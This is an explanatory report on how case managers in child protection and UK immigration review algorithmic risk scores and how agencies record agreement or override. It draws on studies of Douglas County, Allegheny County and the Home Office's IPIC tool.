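# How case managers review AI risk scores and record agreement or disagreement

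## What does a case manager do when reviewing an AI risk score?

Case managers assess people's situations and decide on or arrange services, supervision or investigation. Here, the term includes child protection caseworkers, the screeners who handle reports to abuse hotlines, and probation officers. Many of them now work with a risk score, which is a number or band that software computes from records to estimate the chance of a stated future event, such as a new offence or a child's removal from home. A person still makes the decision. The reviewer is whoever looks at the score and has the authority to decide differently, whether that is one worker, a team or a supervisor.

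Agencies use risk scores in child protection, criminal courts, prisons, probation, employment services, immigration and health care, where hospitals may use them to identify patients likely to need readmission. The work is easiest to see in child protection in the United States. More than seven million American children a year come into contact with child protection agencies because somebody reports suspected abuse or neglect, according to Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026), in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* The agency must decide whether to screen each report in, which means sending it for investigation, or screen it out, which means closing it without one.

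### From report to decision

Douglas County, Colorado, has used a risk score in screening since February 2019. The county is a wealthy, fast-growing suburb of Denver and had about 346,000 people in 2018. *Implementing a Child Welfare Decision Aide in Douglas County*, by the tool's developers, Vaithianathan, Dinh and colleagues (2019), describes the procedure in detail.

Most reports arrive by telephone, and police and schools make about half of all reports. If a child seems to be in immediate danger, the county responds at once without a score, because the state's computer system links the people in a report to their past records only overnight. Most other reports wait until the next morning, when two or three small teams review them. Each team has at least one supervisor and two caseworkers, and its members change daily. Colorado requires these meetings, known as RED teams (for "read, evaluate,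 direct"), and about 85 per cent of the county's reports went through them before the county began using the tool.

The team first reads earlier reports about the children and the parents' court records. It then reads the new report, discusses it and reaches a decision. Someone opens the score only after that, and the team considers whether to change its mind. Eiermann and colleagues used transcripts of these meetings and found that reviewing a report took 12 minutes on average, including about three minutes on past records, four and a half on the new report and just under three on the first discussion.

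The team's supervisor approves the result. If the team wants to screen out a report about a child under six, a second supervisor must review the decision. The county also planned for its intake manager and an administrator to review any high-scoring report that a team proposed to close.

The county chose to show the score last after trying both orders during a four-week trial. Showing it first would have saved time, and some thought it might reduce confirmation bias, the habit of looking for evidence that fits a view one already holds. Others worried that a team that saw a high score at the outset would screen the report in without further thought. Showing the score last also means that the team forms its initial judgement without it, so any later change of mind is easy to see. The county also kept the score from the investigators who take over after a report is screened in, so that it would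 not interfere with their judgement.

Case managers sometimes have no score to review. In the period Eiermann and colleagues studied, the tool ran once a day at the close of business, and reports that came in after 5 pm could reach the team without a score. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026) describe another large US county where the case management system displayed scores in morning screening sessions but, because of a technical limit, not in afternoon ones.

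### How the software computes the score

The Centre for Social Data Analytics at Auckland University of Technology built the Douglas County tool. Its researchers had earlier led work on the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, introduced in August 2016 (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2019).

The method starts with past cases whose outcomes are known. Vaithianathan and colleagues assembled 221,519 records from the greater Denver area for reports made between January 2015 and September 2016. Each record paired one child with one report. It included government data on that child and the other people in the report, and whether the child was later removed from home. The tool predicts removal within 24 months if the agency screens the report in. The prediction includes this condition because a closed report starts no investigation that could lead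 to removal.

After the developers removed 41 predictors related to race, 460 remained. Nearly half of these (218) describe the family's use of public benefits. Another 155 cover earlier contact with child welfare and juvenile justice, such as the number of reports that named the child in the past six months. The rest cover age and gender, open cases, and the roles of the people in the current report.

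A logistic regression turns these predictors into a probability. Write *p* for the probability of removal, *x*₁ to *x*₄₆₀ for the predictors and *b*₁ to *b*₄₆₀ for their weights:

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*₄₆₀*x*₄₆₀

The software searches for the weights that best reproduce what happened in the old cases. With 460 predictors, some will line up with the outcome by accident, and a model that leans on those accidents does worse on new families. The developers therefore used a penalised version known as the lasso, which minimises

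prediction error + λ(|*b*₁| + … + |*b*₄₆₀|)

Every weight now adds a penalty, so a predictor that adds little accuracy gets a weight of zero and drops out. A larger λ removes more predictors. The developers fitted the model on about 70 per cent of the records and tested it on the rest. A more elaborate method, which combines hundreds of decision trees, did better in that test, but the developers kept the regression as their "AI" because a weighted sum was easier to run and interpret.

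The last step converts probabilities into the number that workers see. The developers divided the greater Denver records into twenty equal bands, from the 5 per cent with the lowest predicted risk (a score of 1) to the 5 per cent with the highest (a score of 20). Every child on a report gets a score, and the report's overall score is the highest of these.

### Reading the number

A score of 12 means that the predicted risk is higher than in about 55 per cent of the greater Denver records, not that the risk is 12 or 60 per cent. To see how likely removal is at that score, a worker needs the removal rate for each score, which the Douglas County screen also displays.

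Eiermann and colleagues report that, at the time of their study, children with scores under 9 had less than a 5 per cent chance of removal to out-of-home care within 24 months, while children with the top score of 20 had a 35 per cent chance. The top score therefore marks a risk at least seven times as high as scores under 9 do, but about 65 in every 100 children who have it are not removed within that period.

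The outcome of a single case can't show whether the tool's score was wrong. A score of 20 may be sound even if the team screens out the report and nothing happens to the child, as may a score of 4 even if the child is later removed from home. Only a large batch of cases can show whether outcomes occur at the rates the scores predict. In a single case, a reviewer can still have a reason to think that this child differs from others with the same score.

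Removal is also only a stand-in for the harm the county wants to prevent, because it is an action the authorities take. The developers checked the scores against severe, near-fatal and fatal incidents and found that about 27 per cent of these followed an earlier report with a score of 19 or 20, the top tenth of the scale. This is somewhat reassuring, but they used each child's highest earlier score, which inflates the figure for children with many reports.

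### What the score leaves out

Staff training in Douglas County stressed that the score would not reflect the current allegations. This is right in substance. The model takes 26 predictors from the new report, but they cover only the number of people on it and their roles (alleged victim, sibling, alleged perpetrator), not what allegedly happened. If a teacher reported a burned hand and a neighbour reported a dirty kitchen, and both named the same family on the same day, the two reports would get the same score.

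The team, by contrast, can read the allegation. It can consider whether the injury fits the explanation, and whether the person reporting is a nurse or a parent in a custody dispute. It also sees the parents' criminal records, which the tool does not use. And it can notice when a score is low because there is little data. A family new to the area may have almost no history in the county's records. The county's original matching rule also required names, birth dates and Social Security numbers to agree exactly, so a missing birth date could leave some of a person's records unlinked. The county later added rules to improve the matching.

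The score also has an advantage over the team, which cannot weigh hundreds of items of family history in 12 minutes or weigh them the same way every morning. When Vaithianathan and colleagues scored old reports, they found that the county had screened in 46 per cent of children with a score of 1, of whom 0.3 per cent were placed outside the home within two years. It had screened out more than 40 per cent of children with a score of 20, and 27 per cent of those were later reported again and placed outside the home. These figures are the developers' best argument for adding a score. They do not show that every closed report was a mistake, since nearly three quarters of the screened-out children with a score of 20 were not later reported again and placed.

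A worker and a tool can complement each other when they draw on different information. But FREOPP, an American think tank, notes that many child protection tools include details supplied by the person reporting. A worker who raises such a score because the allegation sounds serious may be counting the same fact twice, so reviewers need to know what information a score uses before they correct it.

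### Advice, default or selection

In Douglas County, the score is advisory. A team may investigate a family with a score of 1 or close a report with a score of 20. The team must make a decision in every case, so it cannot follow the score by doing nothing.

An agency can also make the score a default. For example, it could send every report scoring 18 or more to investigation unless a supervisor enters a reason against it. The software could be identical, but the indicated action now goes ahead unless the supervisor deliberately overrides it, which means choosing a different level or action from the one the tool indicates. A supervisor who leaves the default in place may have examined the case and agreed, or may not have looked at it.

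In the third arrangement, the score determines which people the case manager contacts. *Predicting and Preventing Homelessness in Los Angeles* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2024) describes how Los Angeles County's Homelessness Prevention Unit does this. A model with 580 variables covers about 100,000 people who have recently used county health services and appear to have stable housing, and it produces a list of about 10,000 at high risk. County analysts work through the list in random order and remove people who do not qualify. Case managers then write to and call the rest, offering several months of support and money for rent, debts or other needs.

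*Can L.A. stop homelessness before it starts?* (Los Angeles Times, 2025) reports that, in the data behind the model, 24 per cent of the people it flagged became homeless, against 7 per cent of everyone. But the case manager has little to review. In one case the article describes, neither the case manager nor the unit's head could identify any specific factor, beyond use of county services, that had put the client on the list. Most of the staff's effort goes into making contact. *Early Outcomes from the Los Angeles County Homelessness Prevention Unit* (Blackwell, Caprara and colleagues, 2025) reports that 335 (21 per cent) of the 1,620 people referred for outreach between May 2022 and February 2023 enrolled. The share rose to 35 per cent over the next nineteen months, during which the unit set up a specialist outreach team. It is not yet known whether the programme prevents homelessness, and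 results from a randomised trial are due in 2027. Los Angeles County (2025) kept 300 places for the programme in a draft spending plan for 2026–27.

Case managers catch some errors when they contact people on the list. LAist's *Los Angeles Is Using AI To Predict Who Might Become Unhoused* describes a case manager who sometimes reaches a person who has already lost their home, and has to explain that they no longer qualify. Case managers can't catch cases where the list leaves out someone who will become homeless, because they see only the names on it. California Policy Lab's *The Homelessness Prevention Unit* reports that about six in ten of the people who became homeless in its test data were not on the list. Douglas County's teams, by contrast, see every report that comes to them, whatever its score.

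### Deference, distrust and picking what fits

Automation bias is a tendency to over-rely on an automated system (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, 2024). A person may follow a tool's output despite available information that it is wrong, or miss a problem because the tool did not flag it. The research review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found that automation bias leads to both kinds of error. A screener who closes a report of a child with a fresh injury because the risk score is only 2 has made the second kind.

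Algorithm aversion means giving a tool's output less weight than its accuracy deserves, often after seeing the tool make a mistake. For example, a screener might close a report with a score of 4, learn months later that the child has gone into care, and ignore low scores from then on. But even an accurate tool would produce a few such cases every year, because a small share of low-scoring children do enter care.

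With selective adherence, the reviewer follows the tool when it confirms what they already believe and discounts it otherwise. A team that thinks a report is trivial accepts a score of 2 as confirmation but would have attributed a score of 17 to old history, much as workers in the Douglas County transcripts explained away scores that surprised them. The objection about old history may be sound, but the team raises it only against the 17 even though it applies equally to the 2.

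A single decision rarely shows why a team disagreed with a score. A team that screens out a report with a score of 19 may distrust the tool in general or dislike this particular score. It may also have read in the report that a counsellor is already working with the family, which the model could not take into account.

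## How is agreement or disagreement recorded?

A screening team might close a report with a score of 19 because a counsellor already visits the family every week. Someone reviewing the case a year later may or may not be able to find that reason, depending on what the agency's software stored at the time. The software may have recorded only that someone opened the score, or it may also have recorded the team's own view of the case from before anyone saw the score. Several other kinds of record fall between these two, and an agency can combine them.

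### What each kind of record keeps and loses

The least detailed record is a log entry showing who opened the score and when. If the log shows that nobody opened it, the score can't have influenced the decision. The times also show whether the score was opened before or after the decision. But a log can't show that anyone considered the score. In Allegheny County, generating a score became a standard step in screening, so a log would have shown the tool in use in almost every case. Yet Hornby Zeller Associates' *Allegheny County Predictive Risk Modeling Tool Implementation* (2018), an evaluation commissioned by the county, found that 31 per cent of the 16 screeners who answered a survey two months after the launch rarely or never used the tool to inform their recommendation. In a later survey, three screeners said they had formed their recommendation before they ran the score.

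An analyst can also infer agreement afterwards by comparing each decision with its score. This takes none of the case managers' time and works on old records, but the analyst must first convert each score from 1 to 20 into advice to investigate or close. For example, a team might close reports with scores of 3, 8 and 12 and investigate reports with scores of 15 and 19. If the analyst treats 15 and over as advice to investigate, the team agreed with the tool every time. If the cutoff is 11 or 18 instead, the team agreed four times out of five. The apparent disagreement is over the report that scored 12 in the first case and the one that scored 15 in the second.

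Inferred agreement may also be coincidence. In the large county that Haim and Vaithianathan describe, screeners saw no scores during afternoon sessions, but an analyst could still calculate an agreement rate for those sessions. The analyst also needs the score exactly as it appeared on screen. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services acknowledges that a fault displayed some wrong scores during the tool's first year there, so a score recalculated later might not be the one the screener saw.

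An agree/disagree field records the reviewer's stated view, so the analyst doesn't have to guess it. The team with the counsellor would tick "disagree". The field can also record a disagreement that didn't change the decision, such as a team's view that a score was far too low for a family it was going to investigate anyway. But the team fills in the field after seeing the score, and the answer doesn't show what the team disagreed with. If the software fills in "agree" in advance, an unchanged field is as ambiguous as any other unchanged default.

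An agency can also require a reason for each override. With reason codes, the reviewer picks from a fixed list, and an analyst can count the choices across thousands of cases. A reviewer who overrides a score because a counsellor is already visiting could pick "Services already in place". Reasons that the list's writers didn't foresee end up under "other". Free text can record much more detail, such as how long the counsellor has been visiting and who confirmed it, but somebody has to read it. With either method, the agency usually doesn't learn why reviewers agreed with the tool, because they only have to explain overrides.

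If an override needs a supervisor's approval, the record includes the supervisor's name and judgement, but it can omit disagreements that the supervisor rejected. Suppose the supervisor hears about the counsellor but still sends the family for investigation. The final decision then matches the score, so the case counts as agreement unless the software stores the worker's recommendation separately. Disagreement also goes unrecorded when a worker expects a refusal and never asks for an override.

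The most informative record is a judgement that the worker enters before seeing the score. For example, two teams might each see a score of 19 and decide to screen in, when one had first written "screen out" and the other "screen in". Both end in agreement with the score, but it can have changed only the first team's decision. None of the other records reliably distinguishes these two teams. An early judgement still needs a field for reasons to show why the worker made it. Comparing the judgement with the score also works only if the worker and the tool are assessing the same thing, which proved difficult to achieve in Allegheny County.

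### The screening pipeline in Allegheny County

Allegheny County uses its tool for general protective services reports, which Pennsylvania law allows the county to investigate or dismiss at its discretion. Before August 2016, screeners gathered information about these reports and supervisors made the decisions. When the county introduced the score, it gave screeners a larger role in the decisions.

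A screener now takes the details from the caller and searches the county's records on the family. Under the procedure introduced with the tool, the screener next rated the report from 1 to 3 for risk and from 1 to 3 for the severity of any threat to the child's safety, and the county multiplied the two. The screener looked at the tool's score only after giving these ratings, and the software locked the rating once the score was on screen. The screener then recommended screening the report in or out, and a supervisor approved or changed the recommendation.

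The first version of the tool had two models. One predicted whether someone would report the child again, and the other predicted whether the child would go into foster care. If the second model gave a score of 18 or more, the report was screened in by default. This was called a "mandatory" screen-in, but a supervisor could override it if other facts about the family justified closing the report. According to the Department's research summary, supervisors overrode about a quarter of mandatory screen-ins.

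In an invented example, a report has a placement score of 19. The screener has rated it 1 for risk and 1 for safety, and asks to close it. The supervisor agrees. From the rating, the score and the final decision, an analyst can tell that the screener saw little danger before looking at the score, that the default was to investigate, and that the supervisor departed from that default. Most of the records above would hold less than this. The analyst can learn the reason only if someone wrote it in the case notes. To help screeners document and justify their recommendations, the county had the software copy data on each family's use of services into the case file.

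The early rating is hard to compare with the tool's score because the two measure different risks. A member of the county's staff told Hornby Zeller Associates that screeners used "risk" to mean an imminent risk of serious harm, while the tool's scores referred to the chance of a later report or foster placement. A screener who rates a report 1 for risk and then sees a score of 19 may therefore not disagree with the tool, since a child can be safe this week and still be likely to enter care within two years. Multiplying the risk and safety ratings also hides which one was high, because high risk with a mild safety threat (3 × 1) gives the same result as low risk with a severe threat (1 × 3).

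One screener wanted the rating boxes to stay unlocked after the score appeared, so that staff could adjust their recommendations. Workers should be able to act on new information, but if the new rating replaces the old one, the county loses its only evidence of what the worker thought before seeing the score. A second box for a revised rating would let staff record a change while keeping the original rating.

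The county has since changed both the tool and the rule. It dropped the model that predicted new reports, because a high score there could reflect things other than serious abuse or neglect. The tool now predicts only whether a judge will order the child's removal from home within two years. The Department's April 2024 account describes two labels, a "high-risk protocol" and a "low-risk protocol", which depend on the children's ages as well as the score:

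| Score | Children | What the screener sees | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–20 | At least one under 16 | "High-risk protocol" | Screen in |
| 18–20 | None under 16 | The score | None |
| 13–17 | Any age | The score | None |
| 1–12 | At least one under 7 | The score | None |
| 1–12 | All 7 or older | "Low-risk protocol" | Screen out |

Intake supervisors can override either default, and the Department says they do so regularly. Under the first version, only closing a high-scoring report counted as an override. Now investigating a low-scoring family with older children does too, so the county can see both kinds of override.

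However, the override count covers only the first and last rows of the table. A report with a score of 15 has no default to override, so an analyst who wants to know whether screeners agree with the tool on such reports has to choose a cutoff score. Under the high-risk protocol, the label also keeps screeners from telling an 18 from a 20. A good record would therefore store both the label the screener saw and the underlying score.

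### Accept, reject or hold at the Home Office

The Home Office, the British interior ministry, has a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which applies fixed "business rules", written by its developers, to immigration records. It picks out people for a particular next step, such as preparing their removal from the country or moving them to digital reporting, a way of checking in with the authorities while on immigration bail. IPIC doesn't produce a risk score, but it raises the same questions about recording because caseworkers accept or reject each of its recommendations.

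*Automating the hostile environment*, by the campaign group Privacy International, which spent a year requesting documents about the tool, reported that officials have to explain a rejection but not an acceptance. The training guides that the Home Office eventually released confirm this, though the explanation need not be written. According to Privacy International's (2025) complaint to the data protection regulator, a caseworker who rejects a recommendation must choose an answer from a menu headed "why do you want to reject this case" and can then add details in an optional text box. The Home Office blacked out every answer on the menu except "reason not listed". By choosing that answer and leaving the text box blank, a caseworker can reject a recommendation without giving a reason.

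Caseworkers can also put a recommendation on hold, which again requires choosing an option from a menu. In the version for people whose applications to the EU Settlement Scheme failed, caseworkers who choose "other" must type a reason, so putting a recommendation on hold can take more writing than rejecting it.

The time limits also differ. In the guides for returns, digital reporting and tracing people who have absconded, a caseworker has five days to change an acceptance and 20 days to change a rejection. Privacy International calls these features "design nudges" towards acceptance. The argument has some force, especially because a caseworker who rejects a recommendation must also update other Home Office systems so that the same person doesn't come up again. But accepting a recommendation takes work too. The Home Office told the regulator that acceptance doesn't start the action, because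 staff still have to enter it in the main casework system. Figures on how often caseworkers accept and reject recommendations would help show whether the design influences their decisions. The Home Office could publish these figures, since managers can already run reports on everything caseworkers do in the tool over periods of up to six months.

According to the guides, caseworkers give reasons for rejection "to assist in identifying issues in the business rules and/or data". These reasons can only reveal problems that a caseworker noticed. If a rule wrongly picks out a hundred people and caseworkers accept the result in ninety cases, the Home Office gets reasons for the ten rejections but no comment on the ninety acceptances. It can't tell which of the ninety came from someone who checked the file. Asking for a reason in a random sample of acceptances would help it find out, and would also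 remove some of the incentive to accept.

Even a well-explained rejection may become hard to interpret. The Home Office's data protection assessment suggests that the tool keeps each recommendation for at least five years but deletes the other personal data. A later reviewer could see that a caseworker rejected a recommendation, but would have to use other systems to reconstruct the data as it was at the time.

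The latest date on any guide that Privacy International cites is November 2023, and the form may have changed since. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a study for the Open Rights Group, still lists the tool among the systems that the immigration authorities are trialling or using.

### Disputing the estimate or disputing the action

Most of these records don't show whether a reviewer who overrode the tool thought its estimate was wrong, or thought the estimate was right but wanted a different response. That distinction is important to anyone who wants to learn from the records.

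Screeners in Allegheny County raised both kinds of objection, which an override count does not distinguish. One told Hornby Zeller Associates that the score could not allow for a family's expected improvement, for instance when services were already helping. That screener was disputing the estimate, believing the child's chance of entering care to be lower than the tool predicts. Others objected to mandatory screen-ins for families who already had an open case. One remarked that active cases always score high. These screeners could accept the scores and still object, because the family already had a caseworker, to whom screeners pass on new reports, and another screen-in would add little.

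A decision that matches the default can also hide a team's doubts about the score. A team may think a 19 is far too high for a family but still send the report for investigation, the default for that score, because the child has an unexplained bruise.

Sometimes the form has no place to dispute the score itself. In November 2022, the Home Office began using a second tool, the Electronic Monitoring Review Tool, to help decide whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK* describes two outputs. One was a "harm score", which set the minimum time a person would spend on the ankle tag. The other was a recommendation to keep the tag or switch to a device that isn't fixed to the body, which was the part caseworkers could accept or reject. A caseworker who thought the harm score was wrong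 could reject the recommendation, but that would not record what was wrong with the score. The Home Office has said it stopped using the tool in August 2023 because there was too little evidence that it improved efficiency. Privacy International disputes this, citing a May 2024 letter that mentions an automated recommendation in an individual case.

Two questions are enough to separate disagreement with the estimate from disagreement with the indicated action. Is the estimate about right for this child? If the estimate were right, would the indicated action be right too? The invented record below shows answers to both questions for two reports that arrive on the same morning.

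| Field | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement before the score (locked) | Removal within two years: unlikely. Screen out. | Removal within two years: quite likely. Screen out and alert the current caseworker. |
| Score and time opened | 19, at 10.43 | 19, at 11.16 |
| Action indicated | Screen in | Screen in |
| Is the estimate of removal within two years about right for this child? | No, too high | Yes |
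| Why? | Seven of the nine earlier reports concern another man with the father's name. | The history is recent and accurate. |
| If the estimate were right, would the indicated action be right? | Yes | No |
| Why? | A family with that history would need an investigation. | The family has had an open case since January. The caseworker will visit tomorrow. |
| Decision | Screen out | Screen out |
| Supervisor | Approved after checking both men's birth dates | Approved after phoning the caseworker |
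| Follow-up | Records team to separate the two men, then rerun the score | Managers to consider whether open cases should have this default |

An ordinary override log would record these two reports identically, with a score of 19, a default to screen in, a decision to screen out and a supervisor's approval, even though they call for different responses. For report A, the county should correct the data. If the score falls to 5 once the two men's records are separate, the screener was right about the cause. For report B, the score needs no correction. The screener questioned the county's rule, which is for managers to settle. If an analyst took that override as a sign that the tool had overestimated the risk, and adjusted the model to match, the tool would start to give low scores to families who are at high risk.

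The first question should name the event and the period it covers. If the form has a box marked only "risk", some workers will answer about removal, some about harm and some about whether the child is safe tonight. Allegheny County's public web page, *Allegheny Family Screening Tool*, describes the score as the likelihood of a child "experiencing harm" within two years, but the model predicts removal by a judge. The question should also offer "can't tell" as an answer, because a screener with only one phone call to go on often won't know.

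A fuller form takes longer to complete. Allegheny County makes more than 80 intake decisions a day, so two extra questions at 15 seconds each would take about 40 minutes of staff time daily, and written reasons would take far longer. A county could ask the two questions in every case but require written reasons only for overrides and for, say, one agreement in ten, chosen at random. The county would then learn something about why staff agree without doubling their paperwork.

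The follow-up field is useful only if its contents reach someone who can act on them. *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), from the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, describes a failure of this kind in a different system. In October 2024 the Home Office replaced its border information platform with one called Helios, in which staff could no longer correct records themselves and had no dedicated way to report errors. In the first ten days they sent 87 correction requests to the old system's team, which could not change the new records. The Home Office had also told staff to leave personal information out of their error reports, which made it almost impossible to correct the right person's record.

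## How do case managers use the score when they decide?

Eiermann and colleagues studied video of screening meetings because logs and forms don't capture what a team says before filling them in. Douglas County filmed 52 meetings soon after it introduced its tool, as part of a randomised trial. 41 of the recordings saved properly, and their transcripts cover 207 reports. The trial randomly assigned each report to a team that could open the score or to one that could not. The paper doesn't give the number in each group, so its findings about reactions to the score come from an unknown share of the 207 reports.

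### Matching, middling and surprising scores

Teams with access opened the score last, as the county's procedure required. If the score matched their view, they acknowledged it and moved on to the next report. Eiermann and colleagues found no case in which anyone questioned a matching score.

Scores in the middle of the scale frustrated people. One team couldn't decide about a complicated report, opened the score, found an 8 and still couldn't decide. A caseworker on another report called 12 a "very neutral number" and didn't know what it meant. The same screen showed removal rates, which teams could have used to decide how high a risk justified an investigation, but none did. An 8 out of 20 meant a removal risk below 5 per cent, so the undecided team could have taken it as mild support for closing the report.

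Team members often guessed the score before they looked. One guessed 8, heard that the score was 15, asked whether the family had much history, and decided to "stick with 8". This was presumably a joke, but when a score surprised them, teams usually did look for what the tool had got wrong and seldom reconsidered their own decision.

Some of their explanations were about a family's past. A team closed a report with a score of 19 because the earlier reports and the worries about drug or alcohol use were "from the past" and the agency had already investigated them. Caseworkers used the same argument about low scores. In one family, a divorce seemed to have set off a parent's drinking, and a caseworker reasoned that the score was probably low because the records held only a single drink-driving charge. The caseworker was right that the records would miss a recent crisis, but the tool didn't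 use parents' criminal records, so the charge could not have affected the score.

Other explanations focused on one risk factor. One report alleged that parents were abusing alcohol but added that they had been sober for two weeks, and the team attributed the high score to the alcohol. This was doubtful because the tool didn't use the allegations in a new report. Staff had received three hours of training on the tool, but the training didn't cover the technical details, and some staff admitted they hadn't read the materials.

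Teams also pointed to facts that the tool lacked. They explained four decisions to close a report by saying that social workers were already in contact with the family or that a parent already had a referral to a substance abuse counsellor. In another case, they thought the score reflected old allegations against a biological parent the child didn't stay with overnight, while the new report was about a step-parent the child sometimes lived with.

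### How often the score changed a decision

Eiermann and colleagues tested whether decisions followed the scores by fitting a logistic regression:

log(odds of screening in) = *a* + *b* × score

They estimated *b* at −0.02 (standard error 0.04, p = 0.72), so each extra point on the score went with odds about 2 per cent lower, a difference that chance could easily produce. They took this as confirmation that scores rarely led teams to reconsider.

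The regression can't distinguish teams that ignored the score from teams that were slightly influenced by it. The 95 per cent confidence interval for *b* runs from about −0.10 to 0.06, so a score ten points higher could go with anything from roughly 0.4 to 1.8 times the odds of investigation. Decisions were only weakly related to the scores even before anyone could see them. In the old reports that the developers scored, the screen-in rate was less than 14 percentage points higher for children with a score of 20 than for those with a score of 1. Spread evenly over the scale, that rise corresponds to a *b* of at most 0.03, which lies inside the interval.

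The transcripts are better evidence because they show what happened after each score appeared. Only two decisions changed, both from closing a report to acting on it. In one, a team had decided to close a physical abuse report that lacked crucial information. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker returned to some lacerations that might have come from scratching, though nobody could rule out abuse. In the other, the team had closed a sexual abuse allegation because the child already had an open case. A score of 20 made one member uncomfortable, so the team messaged the colleagues handling that case and proposed a single investigation. In both cases, the team took an existing doubt more seriously because of the score, although it added no facts about the child.

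Two changes is a small number, but it is hard to say how small because the paper doesn't report how often a team and a score clearly disagreed.

The study covers one county in the first months of a new tool, and the county has since updated the tool and moved the meetings online. The workers knew that researchers would study the recordings, which might have made them more careful to open the score or more eager to show their own reasoning. Eiermann and colleagues thought self-censorship unlikely because the teams chatted freely about their private interests. The researchers also couldn't track individual speakers across meetings, so a few outspoken people may have made many of the objections.

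Reviewers responded more strongly to scores in Northampton County. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo found in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* that supervisors there who received a score arranged more services and foster placements for the children at highest predicted risk.

### Five years on in Allegheny County

Workers in Allegheny County had used their tool for almost five years when researchers visited the screening office in July 2021. Over two visits, the researchers watched and interviewed nine screeners and four supervisors. Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, studied how these workers understood and relied on the tool. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, studied how they corrected for its faults. Because both papers draw on the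 same fieldwork, their agreement adds little evidence.

The county had deliberately told workers little about the model, for fear that they would adjust the data to get the score they wanted. They learned by experiment instead. Like the Douglas County teams, they guessed scores before running them. Some also ran the score without a particular relative, added that person and ran it again to see the difference. Kawakami and colleagues set the resulting beliefs against the model's documentation:

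| What workers believed | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Many earlier reports raise the score | They did |
| Younger children get higher scores | Largely true |
| More people on a report raise the score | More parents, victims or alleged perpetrators raised it, but more children lowered it |
| Use of public services raises the score | Substance abuse records raised it slightly, records of neurotic disorders lowered it slightly, and welfare records had not counted since November 2018 |
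| The allegation makes little difference (some workers) | Broad categories of allegation had counted since 2018 |

The workers did well with so little help, but their mistakes could affect decisions. A screener who discounts a score because the family receives welfare is correcting for something the model no longer uses. The correction might still be partly right. One supervisor told Cheng and colleagues that other records the model does use may correlate with poverty.

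Experimenting with the score could also confuse people. One supervisor ran the same report several times and saw the score fall from 14 to 7 with no apparent change in the data. One screener tried not to "go super crazy" when entering allegation types that they thought would raise the score unfairly. A worker who does this may never need to override the score, and the log will then show agreement with a score the worker influenced.

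Workers most often compensated for a score when they thought it reflected a family's contact with public agencies but not its present situation. Six screeners and three supervisors said the tool scored families with a lot of this contact too high and families with little of it too low. One screener described a case where the score seemed high because of the father's records, but he was in jail and had no contact with the child. Parents in custody disputes sometimes reported each other repeatedly, and each report could raise the score. A screener quoted on the blog of GroupLens (2022), a research group at the University of Minnesota, thought a prison term ten years ago had nothing to do with today.

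Screeners also corrected for scores they thought were too low. Cheng and colleagues watched a screener handle a report that a mother was withholding her daughter's prescribed mental health medicine. The tool's default was to close the report, but the screener planned to override it because the allegation was serious and an earlier report had made a similar allegation. Another screener wanted to investigate a mother of four whose score was 11. The report combined alleged drug use, young children, recent truancy and untreated dental problems, and the screener said that one or two of these alone would not have been enough.

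Some objections were unrelated to accuracy. In one case the score was 20, but the child was already in custody, so the screener saw no point in investigating the family. Several workers also doubted that removal was worth predicting. One observed that the agency's involvement raises the chance of removal, because only the agency can remove a child.

Workers relied on the score most when they were unsure. All four supervisors and some screeners said it helped them with doubtful reports, and one screener followed it more when in a hurry. But it helped only when it was high or low. Workers generally disregarded scores between about 10 and 14, as the Douglas County teams did with theirs.

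Workers' accounts of their own independence warrant some caution. One screener told researchers that the score had never changed their recommendation. The researchers then watched the same person switch from closing a report to investigating it after seeing a high score, explaining, "I have to recommend it". The score was too low to trigger the county's mandatory screen-in. Some workers agreed with high scores because they believed managers were monitoring how often they overrode the scores. Experience may also matter. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) found that less experienced screeners' decisions followed the score more closely than senior workers' did.

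### What the corrections added up to

Cheng and colleagues compared the county's decisions between August 2016 and May 2018 with a hypothetical rule of investigating every child with a score of 15 or more. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison with better data that the county later provided. The rule would have screened in 67.9 per cent of Black children and 50.0 per cent of white children, a gap of 17.9 percentage points. In the workers' actual decisions, the gap was 7.1 points.

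The interviews suggest that workers may narrow the racial gap without trying to when they discount a family's contact with public agencies, because Black families tend to have more of it. Some workers also took account of racial bias in who gets reported. But the interviews took place at least three years after the decisions. A narrower gap also doesn't prove that the workers' corrections were right, because some of the difference may reflect real differences in need. Rittenhouse, in a paper accepted in May 2026, made a different comparison and found that introducing the tool reduced racial disparities in screening. Both findings can be true, because workers with the tool may treat families more evenly than the tool alone would, and more evenly than they did before they had it.

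The new data reversed the result on accuracy. In the first analysis, the rule matched later events for 51.0 per cent of children and the workers matched them for 46.5 per cent. In the second, the figures were 48.4 per cent for the rule and 50.4 per cent for the workers. Stapleton and colleagues concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

### What workers wanted changed

Most requests were for explanations. Workers wanted to know which facts had driven a score, how much each counted and which relatives had contributed. For one worker, the top three influences would have been enough. Another wanted to remove items from a case and see how the score changed; workers were already running similar experiments unofficially. Workers also wanted more than a number for mid-range scores, and some wanted help justifying their decisions to the investigators, who don't see the score.

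*A Case Study of Algorithmic Decision-Making in Child Welfare Agencies* (Farley, Loper and colleagues, 2023) reports similar complaints at two county agencies. Staff, especially supervisors, valued the score as extra information, but workers had trouble understanding it and found it a poor fit with the content of reports and what the law required of them.

The county's worry about manipulation is reasonable, because explaining the model could make manipulation easier. But workers experimented with the inputs despite the secrecy, and because the model hadn't been explained to them, they corrected for things it didn't do.

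### Sound correction or a protected first impression?

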